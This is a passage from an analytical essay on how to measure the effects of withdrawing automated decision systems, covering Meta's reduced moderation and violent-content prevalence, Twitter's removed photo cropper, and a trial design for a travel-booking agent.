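| October to December 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| January to March 2025 | About 0.09% | People shared more of it, and Meta was reducing mistakes |
| July to September 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new training and procedures for the reviewers who label samples |
| October to December 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automatic detection |
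| April to June 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The figure tripled in a year and a half. Meta attributed an increase in the second quarter of 2025 to its efforts to reduce mistakes, so some of the rise came from the withdrawal. The later fall, after Meta adjusted its automatic detection, also suggests that automation had been useful. But wars and other violent events affect how much violent footage people post, and better-trained reviewers will find more of it in the same sample. A before-and-after comparison can't separate these causes.

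Meta could have measured the effect of the new labelling by having its retrained reviewers relabel a sample from 2024. The same problem will arise when Meta uses AI to help measure prevalence, as it has said it will. SMEX also points out that Meta loosened some of its rules in January 2025, so posts that used to count as violations may no longer count. Prevalence could then stay flat while people saw more of what the old rules banned. Reviewers could check for this by applying both sets of rules to the same posts.

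Outside studies found much larger changes, but they also have problems. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* describes a study of comments aimed at 100 members of the US House of Representatives, half from each party, in the six months before and after the change. Threats of physical violence rose from 1,800 to 7,600. AI models labelled the comments with about 79% accuracy. A steady error rate would inflate both counts but wouldn't alone produce a fourfold rise. But American politics also changed a great deal in those months, and an increase in comments of every kind would include more threats. The study and Meta's figures may both be right, because a sharp rise in threats against a few hundred politicians would barely change an average across everything people view on Facebook.

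UltraViolet's *New Report Finds Increase in Harmful Content on Meta Platforms* describes a survey of 7,000 users, mostly women and LGBTQ people, in which 72% said they saw more hate against protected groups. An average across all users could easily hide what these people experience, so the result deserves attention. However, they were reporting impressions of a widely reported change, and the survey had no comparison group. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's widely quoted figure of 277 million more harmful posts a year, repeated in NYU's *277 million more harmful posts could flood Facebook and Instagram, study says*, is a forecast, so it can't show what happened.

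The effects may also differ between countries. *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms*, from the Oversight Board that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, criticised Meta for announcing the changes "hastily". It asked the company to assess whether relying less on automatic detection would have uneven consequences, especially in countries with armed conflicts. User reports are a weaker substitute for detection where people are fleeing a war or where those who see a violent post approve of it.

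Meta could have answered many of these questions inexpensively by letting the old software keep flagging posts without removing them, then having reviewers judge a random sample of the flagged posts. That would have shown how many harmful posts stayed up because of the change, how many people saw them, and how many harmless posts were spared from removal. Splitting the sample by country and language would have addressed the board's question too.

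### What Twitter needed to count

Twitter published no measure of harm after it removed its cropper, but its trial of uncropped photos could have provided one. If Twitter chose the trial's users at random, it had most of what it needed for a good comparison.

It could also have run the old model on new photos without showing the results, and compared the model's crops with the previews people saw. Suppose that, in 10,000 group photos, the model would have left out 3,000 people, 1,650 of them with darker skin, and the actual previews left out 700, 400 of them with darker skin. A fixed rule cut some of those 700 out of very tall photos, and the person posting cropped out the rest.

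| | With the model | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| People left out | 3,000 | 700 |
| Of whom, people with darker skin | 1,650 | 400 |
| Their share of those left out | 55% | 57% |

The removal slightly increased the disparity that Twitter's audit had measured, but 1,250 fewer people with darker skin were missing from previews. Twitter would have needed the total to see how much harm remained and the share to see whether it fell unevenly.

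The lost benefits are harder to count. Twitter could have checked whether people opened or scrolled past more of the tall photos that the app now shrank. A short survey of people who had recently posted a group photo would have shown whether they were happier with the preview.

### Measures for an agent that has lost a decision

The company with the travel agent can let the agent keep choosing flights for a random group of employees while the rest choose their own. If the agent's choices cause a serious problem on 1% of trips and the employees' choices on 0.5%, the company needs about 4,700 trips in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 2,000 trips a month across both groups, that takes nearly five months. More common events, such as changed bookings, will give an earlier indication. The company should record the following for both groups.

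- Trips that go wrong for any reason, including a wrong date or airport that the employee picked.
- Bookings that employees change or cancel within a day, which may mean they didn't want the flight they got.
- Time that employees spend on each booking, especially the slowest tenth of them, and the number of bookings they give up on.
- How often employees choose a different flight from the one the agent would have picked, which the agent can record without showing them.
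- Trips that employees book without the agent, and standing permissions that hand the choice back to it.
- Meetings that move to suit someone's flight, and whether the other people invited could still attend.
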